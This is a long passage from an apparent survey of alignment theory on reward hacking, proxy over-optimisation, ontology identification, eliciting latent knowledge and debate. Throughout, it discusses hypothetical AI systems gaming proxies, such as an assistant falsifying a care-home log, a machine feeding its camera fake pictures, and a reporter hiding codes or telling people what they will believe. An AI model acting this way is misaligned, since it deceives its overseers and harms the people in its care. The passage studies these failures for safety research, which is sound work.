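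Automatic checkers can omit things too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same reward to sound reasoning and a lucky guess with an invented explanation.

### Proxies that nobody can game

A designer might hope to find a proxy that is incomplete but safe, meaning that raising the proxy score never lowers the true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy "unhackable". A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, one has a higher proxy score and the other has a higher true value.

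"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

This robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. If policies can also involve chance, almost no proxies are unhackable. Suppose the proxy and the true reward both give plan A the highest score, 100, and plan B the lowest, 0. Plan C has a true reward of 60 but a proxy score of 40. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B averages 50 on both measures, so plan C is truly better than the coin toss but has a lower proxy score. To rule out every such case, the proxy must place each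 plan at the same point between worst and best as the true reward does, and it then ranks all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies choose actions from the current state alone, the only unhackable proxies are still those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. Limiting the search to policies with nearly the best proxy score does not help. But if there are only finitely many policies, a useful unhackable proxy almost always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them must rank them either as the true reward does or in the opposite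 order.

This impossibility result is less serious than it sounds, because it counts a misranking of a hundredth of a point the same as one of 70 points. A proxy within ε of the true value for every policy is usually hackable, but the loss is still small. A proxy for washing dishes also counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that optimisation will never do any harm, but not a guarantee that the harm will be small.

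### Measurements on language models

The theorems describe what can go wrong, but how often real reward models fail this way is an empirical question. Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work follows. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these judgements. They then optimised against each proxy and measured the gold score.

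The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. Under best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had higher peaks, and so did proxies with more training data, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons taught them almost nothing.

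Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation producing answers unlike those in the training data; noise alone cannot explain it. For instance, if longer answers were always better during training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

The gold standard in this experiment was a program, so it was itself a formal objective. The proxies still went wrong because they were trained on a limited number of comparisons. Over-optimisation can therefore happen even when the target is precise and consistent. A designer who has the formal objective can avoid the problem by optimising it directly, but nobody can do this with human values. The experiment also left out a possible mismatch between the ratings people give and what they want.

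Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores for random strings, which were ambiguous. Independent errors with light tails should not cause a fall like the one in Gao's experiment, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors depend on true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* is therefore better evidence of what could happen with future reward models than of what goes wrong with current ones.

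*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues found that as they increased n on school mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores remained high.

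Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much more optimisation a proxy can support when it is trained on more data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the n with the highest average gold score.

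This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the fit had an R² of 0.992, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Log M reached 0.990, so the results for this proxy hardly distinguish it from √(log M). With the larger proxies and noiseless preferences, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change about a third of the preferences.

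They derive the same pattern from a model in which the true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The gain from optimisation is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the proportion of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit unless there are more data. The returns on data are also poor. Ignoring constants, doubling the limit means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, so a developer who started with 600 would need about 130 billion. The experiment used no human raters, and people's errors may have a different pattern.

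### Staying close to a trusted policy

A proxy is most reliable for the kinds of behaviour people have tested it on. The standard repair is therefore to penalise a system for moving away from a trusted policy, usually in proportion to the KL divergence. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score the system could reach at a given distance from the original policy.

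Heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective. Suppose the assistant follows the trusted policy, except that with probability c/t it picks a plan with a score above t. These rare plans raise its average score by about c or more, however large t is. But Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. The assistant can therefore get an excellent average score with almost no penalty, while the residents' lives are on average no better than before.

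Huang and colleagues use a different penalty, based on the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which discourages large increases in the probability of rare answers more strongly. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of answer y under the trusted policy and $\hat r(y)$ is its proxy score, the new probability is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Here β controls how cautious the system is, and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability rises only in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cut-off, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially with the score.

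In the example with policy C, the theorem's recommended β is about 0.12, which puts the cut-off at about 84 points. The assistant then chooses C just under one per cent of the time, and its plans are worth about 89 points on average. Once there are enough drafts, adding more does not change these figures, whereas the average under best-of-n selection falls to 10 points.

The method guarantees that regret is at most a constant times √κ·ε. The number κ measures how rare the best answers are under the trusted policy, and is 50 here because one draft in 50 is a good plan. No other method that uses only the same samples, probabilities and scores can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that the true objective's values lie in a limited range and that the proxy's average squared error under the trusted policy is small. This is much easier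 to satisfy than accuracy for every policy. But the guarantee is weak for any excellent plan that the trusted policy would almost never produce, because κ is then enormous. The designer must also know κ and ε roughly to choose β.

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) gets a similar effect by adding random noise to the scores before choosing the highest. The noise is meant to protect the privacy of the people who supplied the ratings, but it also makes the system less able to exploit errors in the scores. If these errors are normally distributed and the true reward is bounded, the average error of the chosen answer levels off at the variance of the errors divided by the scale of the noise.

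### Training against a set of correlated proxies

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a weaker assumption, which Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan introduced in 2025. The proxy and the true reward must have a correlation of r over the situations the trusted policy reaches, but they can differ in any way elsewhere. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, so Liu and colleagues train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

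Suppose we rescale both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, and the proxy to have a mean of 0. If the new policy has an average proxy score of P, its true improvement over the trusted policy is at least

$$rP-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-P^2}$$

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the trusted policy's. Take r = 0.8 and P = 1. The smallest possible χ² is then 1, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.8. If χ² is 2, the guarantee falls to 0.2, and if it is 5, the bound is −0.4, so the residents could be worse off than before. The proxy score is the same in all three cases. What matters is how much else about the system's behaviour has changed.

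In five simulated environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those from the earlier method of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, which takes the score of a single proxy and subtracts a penalty for distance.

The guarantee holds only if the proxy correlates with the true objective as assumed and the new policy never enters a situation that the trusted policy always avoids. If care-home staff never falsify the log, their record contains no information about how bad falsification is, and the theorem does not cover a policy that falsifies it. If one careless employee falsifies the log once a year, the theorem covers a policy that falsifies it every day, but χ² is then so large that the bound is useless. Either way, the designer has a good reason to keep the assistant from falsifying the log. The same reasoning would also count against a new kind of care, even if it were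 much better than anything the staff had tried.

### Correcting the proxy with human feedback

People can also change the proxy as its faults appear. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people do this at regular intervals. When the staff spend 8 hours on fall prevention and 2 on company, moving one hour to company raises the value from 16 to 21, so people should switch the proxy to company. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates keep improving true value as long as some attributes are worth more at the margin than others, the system changes the world slowly between updates, and it doesn't waste resources. If the system might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case guarantee.

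Another result shows that a system that can hold every attribute outside the current proxy fixed will converge to the best feasible state if it is given the right sequence of proxies. These results assume that people have one stable utility function with diminishing returns, and that they know at each update which attributes matter most to them. The approach is promising for human values because people don't have to write down the whole function, but holding a large and partly unknown set of attributes fixed is very hard in practice.

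*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates part of the correction. The method starts with a hand-written proxy, such as the average speed of traffic, which cars might maximise by blocking the ramps onto a motorway. It trains a policy on the proxy, and people choose between examples of that policy's behaviour and examples from a reference policy. It then uses their choices to learn a correction to add to the proxy. Where the proxy conflicts with people's preferences, the correction mostly lowers the reward for the behaviour they rejected, because designers tend to err by making rewards too generous. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

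Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a regret bound for a variant of the method, matching an earlier algorithm's bound up to constants. It applies when the environment's states can be listed and the true value of a course of events is a weighted sum of known features. If the list of features leaves out company, no amount of feedback can give company its proper weight. The method also assumes that people are noisily rational when they compare two courses of events, so their choices must reflect the true reward. Staff who compare a week under the assistant with an ordinary week will reject the week with the falsified log only if they can tell that the log was falsified.

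## Objectives about the world and the concepts an AI uses to describe it

Like the assistant, staff who compare weeks of care cannot directly observe how well a resident is living. The log, the cameras and the nurses' impressions are only evidence of it. In most of the theorems so far, a system is scored on states or rewards that the learner can see. An objective about the world itself also needs a reliable connection to whatever the system uses to represent the world. This connection can fail even when the objective is exact and nobody disagrees about it.

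### Making diamond with unlimited computing power

MIRI isolates this difficulty with a thought experiment. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and wants the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. It doesn't matter how the machine makes the diamond or what it takes apart to get the carbon. This goal avoids the earlier difficulties with human values, in keeping with Soares's method of simplifying the problem first.

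The machine has to model the world, predict the results of different plans and choose the one whose predicted future contains the most diamond. The brute-force search described earlier could supply programs that correctly predict its sensor data. The machine can run one of these programs to find out what its camera would show after a given plan, but it has no rule for finding carbon atoms in the program's memory.

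Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives an extreme example. The program that best predicts the camera's data might simulate a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and tries to forecast that data. To measure diamond with this program, a formula would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and this would succeed only if somebody there had already worked out how much diamond the outside world contains.

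The programmer could instead reward something the machine can read, such as pictures of diamonds from its camera. The machine could then get a perfect score by taking control of the camera and feeding it pictures of diamonds. As with the falsified log, its regret would be zero. For this reason, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) rejects goals that depend only on a system's inputs. Such goals are easy to define, but the inputs are a proxy for changes in the environment, and the system may manipulate them.

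### When the model changes its basic concepts

The programmer might make the model readable by fixing its vocabulary in advance. In an example from Arbital, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their machine models every world it considers as a collection of classical atoms, and it represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The programmers can then write the goal as a short formula that counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others.

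The real universe isn't made of indivisible atoms, so none of the machine's hypotheses describes it. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, the simplest hypothesis that still fits is that a universe of classical atoms contains a giant computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the machine's camera shows. The machine would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours as a result.

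A chemist in this position would decide that a carbon atom is really a six-proton nucleus with its electrons, and carry on. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports no known candidate formula for it.

There was an earlier attempt for very small models. De Blanc considers an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's method looks for a translation φ that gives each new square a probability of corresponding to each old one, along with a translation in the other direction. It chooses the pair that lets each model imitate the other's predictions as accurately as possible. If U is the old utility function, the new one is

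$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{o}\varphi(o\mid s)\,U(o)$$

where s is a new square and o an old one. The best translation found in ten runs matched the ends with the ends and divided the middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right end therefore scores 1 and every other square 0, which is what most people would expect.

This works well because the goal was at one end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the same translation would give that square a score of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Whether 0.5 is the right score for the middle square depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second square, and neither model of the corridor contains that information. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models.

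A practical system would probably encounter this problem long before it discovered new physics. According to Arbital, such a system would likely use different levels of description for different tasks, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and revise them whenever it found more efficient ones. For example, the care-home assistant might start with staff categories like "fall" and "agitated", and later replace them with patterns in gait and heart rate that predict its data better. Someone would then have to work out what the old objective means in terms of the new patterns.

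### What human welfare adds

A goal can therefore be formal without being usable. "As much diamond as possible" gives every possible universe a definite score, but a system can optimise it only if its model contains something that corresponds to diamond, if it can find that part of the model, and if that part still corresponds to diamond after the model changes. Goals about paperclips must meet these conditions just as goals about happiness must, so a failure to meet them does not by itself distinguish formal objectives from human values.

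Some goals depend only on things a system can read directly, while others depend on the outside world. A chess program can read the board, and a proof checker can read the whole proof. Many of the goals for which guarantees work best are of the first kind, but human welfare depends on the outside world.

Welfare also makes the translation a moral question. Once the diamond machine's model includes neutrons, it has to classify carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, as carbon or as something else. The programmer could settle this either way without losing much. Arbital compares it with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People formed the concept of a person by dealing with whole human minds, then learned that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have some of those parts, including a smaller frontal cortex, but lack recursive language. Defining "person" by brain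 regions and abilities would therefore imply a view about how much chimpanzees matter.

Something similar could happen in the care home if the assistant replaced the staff's concept of pain with separate variables for nerve signals, facial expressions and complaints. A resident with advanced dementia may have the nerve signals and the expressions but never complain. Any rule that translates "no resident is in pain" into the new variables has to specify whether she counts as being in pain, and more accurate predictions would not settle that question.

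The assistant could ask its designers what they meant. Arbital objects that the problem may then recur, because the system also needs a concept of a designer and might lose track of it when its model of the world changes. This seems less serious for modest changes, since it is easier to preserve a way of reaching the designers than a complete definition of welfare. It would be a serious problem for a system that had revised its whole picture of the world, or that could gain by supplying the designers' answers itself.

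### Two worlds that look alike

Now suppose the assistant has exactly the right concept of welfare but cannot observe it. The usual workaround is to reward the assistant for the expected value of welfare given its observations. If V is the true value and o everything the assistant has observed, the new objective is

$$\hat V(o)=\mathbb{E}[V\mid o]$$

This replaces an unobservable quantity with one the assistant can calculate, and a policy's expected score is the same under both. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that a guarantee about the new objective need not hold for the original one. The expected value averages over all the worlds the assistant considers possible, while people want the guarantee to hold in the world they live in.

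*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two worlds that produce identical observations. In a version set in the care home, a resident cannot speak and shows no visible reaction to anything. Each afternoon the assistant either turns the radio on or leaves the room quiet. In one world she finds the radio soothing, so an afternoon with it is worth 1 and a quiet afternoon is worth 0. In the other world the radio distresses her, and the values are reversed. The assistant thinks the two worlds are equally likely, and nothing it could observe would tell them apart.

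| Policy for 100 afternoons | Value the assistant expects | True value if she likes the radio | True value if she hates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio every day | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Quiet every day | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Toss a coin each day | 50 | 50 on average | 50 on average |

By the assistant's calculation, every policy earns 0.5 an afternoon and none could earn more, so its perceived regret is always zero. But if it plays the radio every day and she hates it, its true regret is

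$$100-0=100$$

which is the largest regret possible. The assistant has made no mistake in its reasoning, and more data would not help. This is also not a trap in the earlier sense, because the assistant could switch to the better policy on any afternoon. No algorithm can guarantee a true regret below 50 in both worlds, so a theorem that promised vanishing true regret would be false. A theorem that promised vanishing perceived regret would be true, but it would not protect the resident.

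*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two further objections to the workaround. First, a goal that is simple in terms of the world may become very complicated when rewritten in terms of observations, so assumptions that a proof needs may no longer be reasonable. Second, a person and an AI system have different observations, and if each one's goals refer only to its own observations, there is no natural way to define what it would mean for those goals to agree.

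### Rewards that an experiment can reveal

Kosoy's first remedy is to exclude rewards that no experiment could detect. Two situations count as the same "instrumental state", and must have the same reward, if each future observation is equally likely in both under every possible course of action. The reward must also vary continuously, and a fifty-fifty mixture of two situations must have the average of their rewards.

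Kosoy proves that these rewards are exactly the ones that some experiment can estimate, meaning a procedure that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward at the moment it began. The experiment may damage what it measures. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maker working inside a closed box with levers on the outside. Opening a shutter shows the shape of the metal, but it also makes the machinery thrash about and ruin the metal. The system therefore has to check its work occasionally and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time. In the care home, waking a resident to ask how well she is sleeping would similarly disrupt her sleep.

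Kosoy also proves a regret bound for a case where the system can see which state it is in but does not know what the state means. An example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It can recognise the balls immediately but must weigh some to learn its reward. If T is roughly the number of steps that matter to the system, the average regret per step is eventually at most

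$$C\,\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t)(D_1+1)(D_2+1)\,\frac{\log T}{T}}$$

where C is a constant, t is the longest average time that an experiment takes, and D₁ and D₂ measure how complicated the possible reward functions are. The number τ measures how much a bad starting point can cost in the long run. If the environment contains traps, τ can be infinite and the bound is then useless. When the system can see its rewards, the corresponding bound has a square root instead of a cube root. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the average regret therefore takes about eight times as many steps with hidden rewards, compared with four times as many with visible ones.

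This is a substantial result because the system can pursue something it usually cannot see. It does not cover the silent resident, because the assistant observes the same things in both of the resident's possible worlds. Kosoy defends this kind of exclusion by comparing such goals to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no observable effect. That reply is fair when no possible experiment could detect the difference, but the resident's distress might show up in a hormone test that the assistant cannot run. Even with the test, somebody would have to decide how much distress each hormone level indicates, whereas the theorem takes both the experiment and its scoring rule as given.

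Another limitation Kosoy mentions is that rewards based on what a system could later observe do not seem to support self-sacrifice, though a bodyguard robot should sometimes sacrifice itself to save the person it protects. The same limitation could matter for an assistant that should accept being replaced by a better one.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes "hidden rewards", which people would find easier to specify. The designer chooses an ontology, a set of states for describing the world, and assigns rewards to those states. The system may use a more detailed model if it comes with a map back to the designer's states. Staff could then write "no resident is in pain" in their own vocabulary. But learning becomes harder because ruling out traps is no longer enough, as the radio example shows. Kosoy leaves open which hidden rewards have an equivalent that experiments can reveal.

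*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also suggests that the designer's ontology should be "undogmatic", so that it does not restrict what the system can expect to observe. Kosoy has since reported a way to construct many such ontologies. The condition is sensible but probably not sufficient. The diamond machine's ontology of classical atoms arguably satisfies it, because a large enough computer made of atoms could produce almost any camera feed. Yet the machine still ends up pursuing diamond in an imaginary universe.

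### Concepts that any good model must contain

Hidden rewards need a map between the designer's concepts and the system's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such a map is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent, which is a variable that nobody observes directly. The theorem uses two conditions on a latent Λ:

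- **Mediation.** Once an agent knows Λ, learning about X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In other words, Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common.
- **Redundancy.** Anyone could work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is "natural". One example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to measure it, and once it is known, the positions of the molecules in one portion give almost no information about the other.

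Suppose both agents' latents satisfy mediation. The theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be read from either X₁ or X₂, so it is among the things they share, and Bob's latent must capture everything they share. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it has in common with X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

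The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then

$$H(\Lambda^{A}\mid\Lambda^{B})\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Both batches nearly always have the same majority result, heads or tails, and the redundancy error is about 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

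For alignment, Alice could be a person and Bob an AI system. If the system's latent satisfies mediation, the first half of the argument requires only that her concept satisfy redundancy. Suppose X₁ is a resident's morning record and X₂ her evening record. A broken hip is obvious from either, so any model that fully explains how the two records are related must contain the information that her hip is broken. Loneliness may be different. If the only sign of it is a remark to her daughter one Sunday morning, the evening record does not reveal it, and a system could predict both records perfectly without any variable for loneliness. The theorem therefore covers concepts that leave clear traces in many places, but much of what makes a life go well may not leave such traces.

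Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not provide it. They acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and that natural latents do not always exist.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions also matters. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel with a million bits of input and a million bits of output. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is then only about 50 bits, but Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

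One commenter replied that Alice and Bob have very different views of the world, so perhaps their concepts ought to differ. That seems right about this example, but people will most want a translation when an AI system predicts things that they cannot. A partial repair constructs each latent by randomly resampling parts of the data. In this example, the repaired latents agree to within about 100 bits on what they imply about the data. The bound generalizes, but it gets looser as the number of variables grows.

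Lorell (2026), in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proves that if a noisy latent is approximately natural for two observables, then some exact function of the data is also approximately natural, with a total error at most a constant C times as large. An earlier proof with C = 9 failed because of a flaw that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found. Lorell produced the new proof with the help of language models and checked it in Lean. It has C = 1771, which contributors soon reduced to 96. With C = 96, a noisy latent with an error of 0.001 bits guarantees an exact one with an error below 0.1 bits. Researchers can therefore look for a concept among exact functions of the data, but the theorem does not show that welfare is such a concept.

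### Asking a model what it knows

Even if an AI system has the right concept, people need a way to access it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One component predicts what the vault's camera would show after any sequence of actions, and a search then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast the false video.

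The natural solution is to train a "reporter", an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train it on simple cases where they are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers whenever people are right. If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better. But when the camera shows a convincing fake, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. In the care home, it would report whatever the staff would believe after reading the falsified log.

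Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" wins the round by describing any consistent scenario in which the method produces a bad reporter.

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Use labels from a person who secretly operated the vault and knows what happened | The reporter simulates a more careful person, who checks for every trick that a human could invent |
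| Let AI assistants teach people more science first | Training may discover facts that would take far more computing power to explain to people |
| Have people adopt the most predictive model directly | That model may have no variable for "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters | With a huge predictor, translating its variables may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalise reporters that use the predictor's later calculations | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear what really happens |

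The last failure is easiest to see with a robber who tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. When the robber tampers with the camera, nobody can tell whether the theft will go ahead, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter pressured to answer early can save effort by reporting what people will believe.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 further proposals, 32 of which won prizes. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, as a direct translator's would. But a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers and vary its answers meaninglessly. Another was to penalise a reporter if its answers change sharply when the predictor's state changes only slightly. This fails for a predictor that stores its knowledge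 as sentences, because inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect. A third was to reward answers that help a second AI system reconstruct the predictor's state. A reporter might then hide a code in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The prizes went to proposals that overcame every previously known counterexample, but the Alignment Research Center found a new one for each of the main families of proposals.

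These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a penalty on computing time would work with cleverly chosen training data. But a guarantee has to exclude every case that its assumptions allow, so one consistent counterexample defeats it, even if no real system would hide codes in answers about the moon. The failures also don't depend on any vagueness in human values, because Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions with clear answers, such as where the diamond is.

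### Whether language models already have the concept

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so perhaps they already use human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell give several reasons to expect different minds to share concepts. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things it might mean. Researchers have found structures in neural networks that seem to represent concepts familiar to people. And developers can successfully merge parts of different networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

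Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* described how this might lead to an aligned system without any theoretical breakthrough. If human values are a natural concept, a system that learns to predict the world might form a concept of them. Developers could then train it further on an imperfect proxy. Using the concept it already has might be easier than learning all the proxy's errors, so the system might end up better aligned than the proxy. Wentworth considered this plausible but not likely.

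A good predictor of people will also have a concept of what people approve of. If raters reward the assistant for a reassuring log, "what the raters approve of" fits the training data at least as well as "what is good for the residents". This is the same ambiguity as between the human simulator and the direct translator, and it remains even when the AI has the right concept.

The evidence for shared concepts may also apply only to current systems. Networks that learn from human text and photographs could converge because they share this source, and a system that learned mostly from its own experiments might form different concepts. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that language models might do some of their thinking in quite alien ways and could become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. It would then be increasingly unclear whether a model's words express its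 own beliefs or predict what a human would say.

Earlier writers on alignment had considered it very difficult to specify a function that judges outcomes roughly as people would. In 2023, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes this way fairly well, and that anyone could question it and read its answers. He concluded that specifying human values was turning out to be easier than those writers had expected. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a highly capable system to know what people value. They argued that the hard part was making a system pursue those values, and that a system can understand a value without acting on it.

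The reply is correct about a system's motives, but it does not fully answer Barnett. Jin and colleagues' method optimises any reward function it is given and requires no prior motivation to do so. If a language model's judgements were accurate enough, developers could use them as that reward function. Barnett's argument is therefore about whether anyone can supply the objective, while the reply is about whether developers can make a system pursue it.

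A serious obstacle to using a language model in this way is that it still judges descriptions of outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves. The model might well give policy C the 10 points it deserves if it is shown an honest account, but it may give the policy 95 if it is shown only the falsified log. A better understanding of human values would not correct this error, because the missing information is about what happened. Language models may have made truthful descriptions much easier to judge, but people still need a way to obtain them.

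Recent evidence also suggests that a model's answers and actions can reflect different priorities. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested four widely used models on the same value conflicts in two formats: multiple-choice questions and tasks that the model carried out as an agent. The same model often showed very different priorities in the two settings. The full benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments and covers 28 systems for classifying values.

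This supports the distinction between stating values and pursuing them, but it does not show that the models have hidden goals, which is a separate concern. Many value conflicts have no single right answer, and the tools and instructions around an agent may affect what it does. *Agent-ValueBench* suggests that efforts to align agents are shifting from the model towards this surrounding software. The result matters more when a model runs a care home than when developers use it only to score care plans and need its judgements to be right, because good answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about how the model will treat the residents.

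## Guarantees that rely on human judgement in place of a formula

People can often judge a particular case without a formula. A care worker, for example, can usually tell whether a resident enjoyed the afternoon, even though she cannot define a good life. Proofs can use such judgements through a method from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The method treats the person as an oracle, an unexplained source of answers, so the proof holds whatever she values and nobody has to write her values down.

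Relying on a person's judgement helps only with questions she can answer. She cannot read ten thousand pages of records or work out every consequence of an advanced system's plan. The theorems below concern how a person who can answer small questions might settle much larger ones with help from AI systems she does not trust.

### Two systems argue and a person decides

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue with each other. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The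 judge then has to settle only that last point. There may be thousands of other arguments about the two places, but if both systems argue as well as possible, they would have used any better one.

To turn this into a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human with H, any procedure whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If the number of turns has a limit of the same kind, Alice can win a debate about question q exactly when

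$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

In words, she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until H decides in her favour. Questions of this form make up the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe.

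Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also give a count for each half of the range. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

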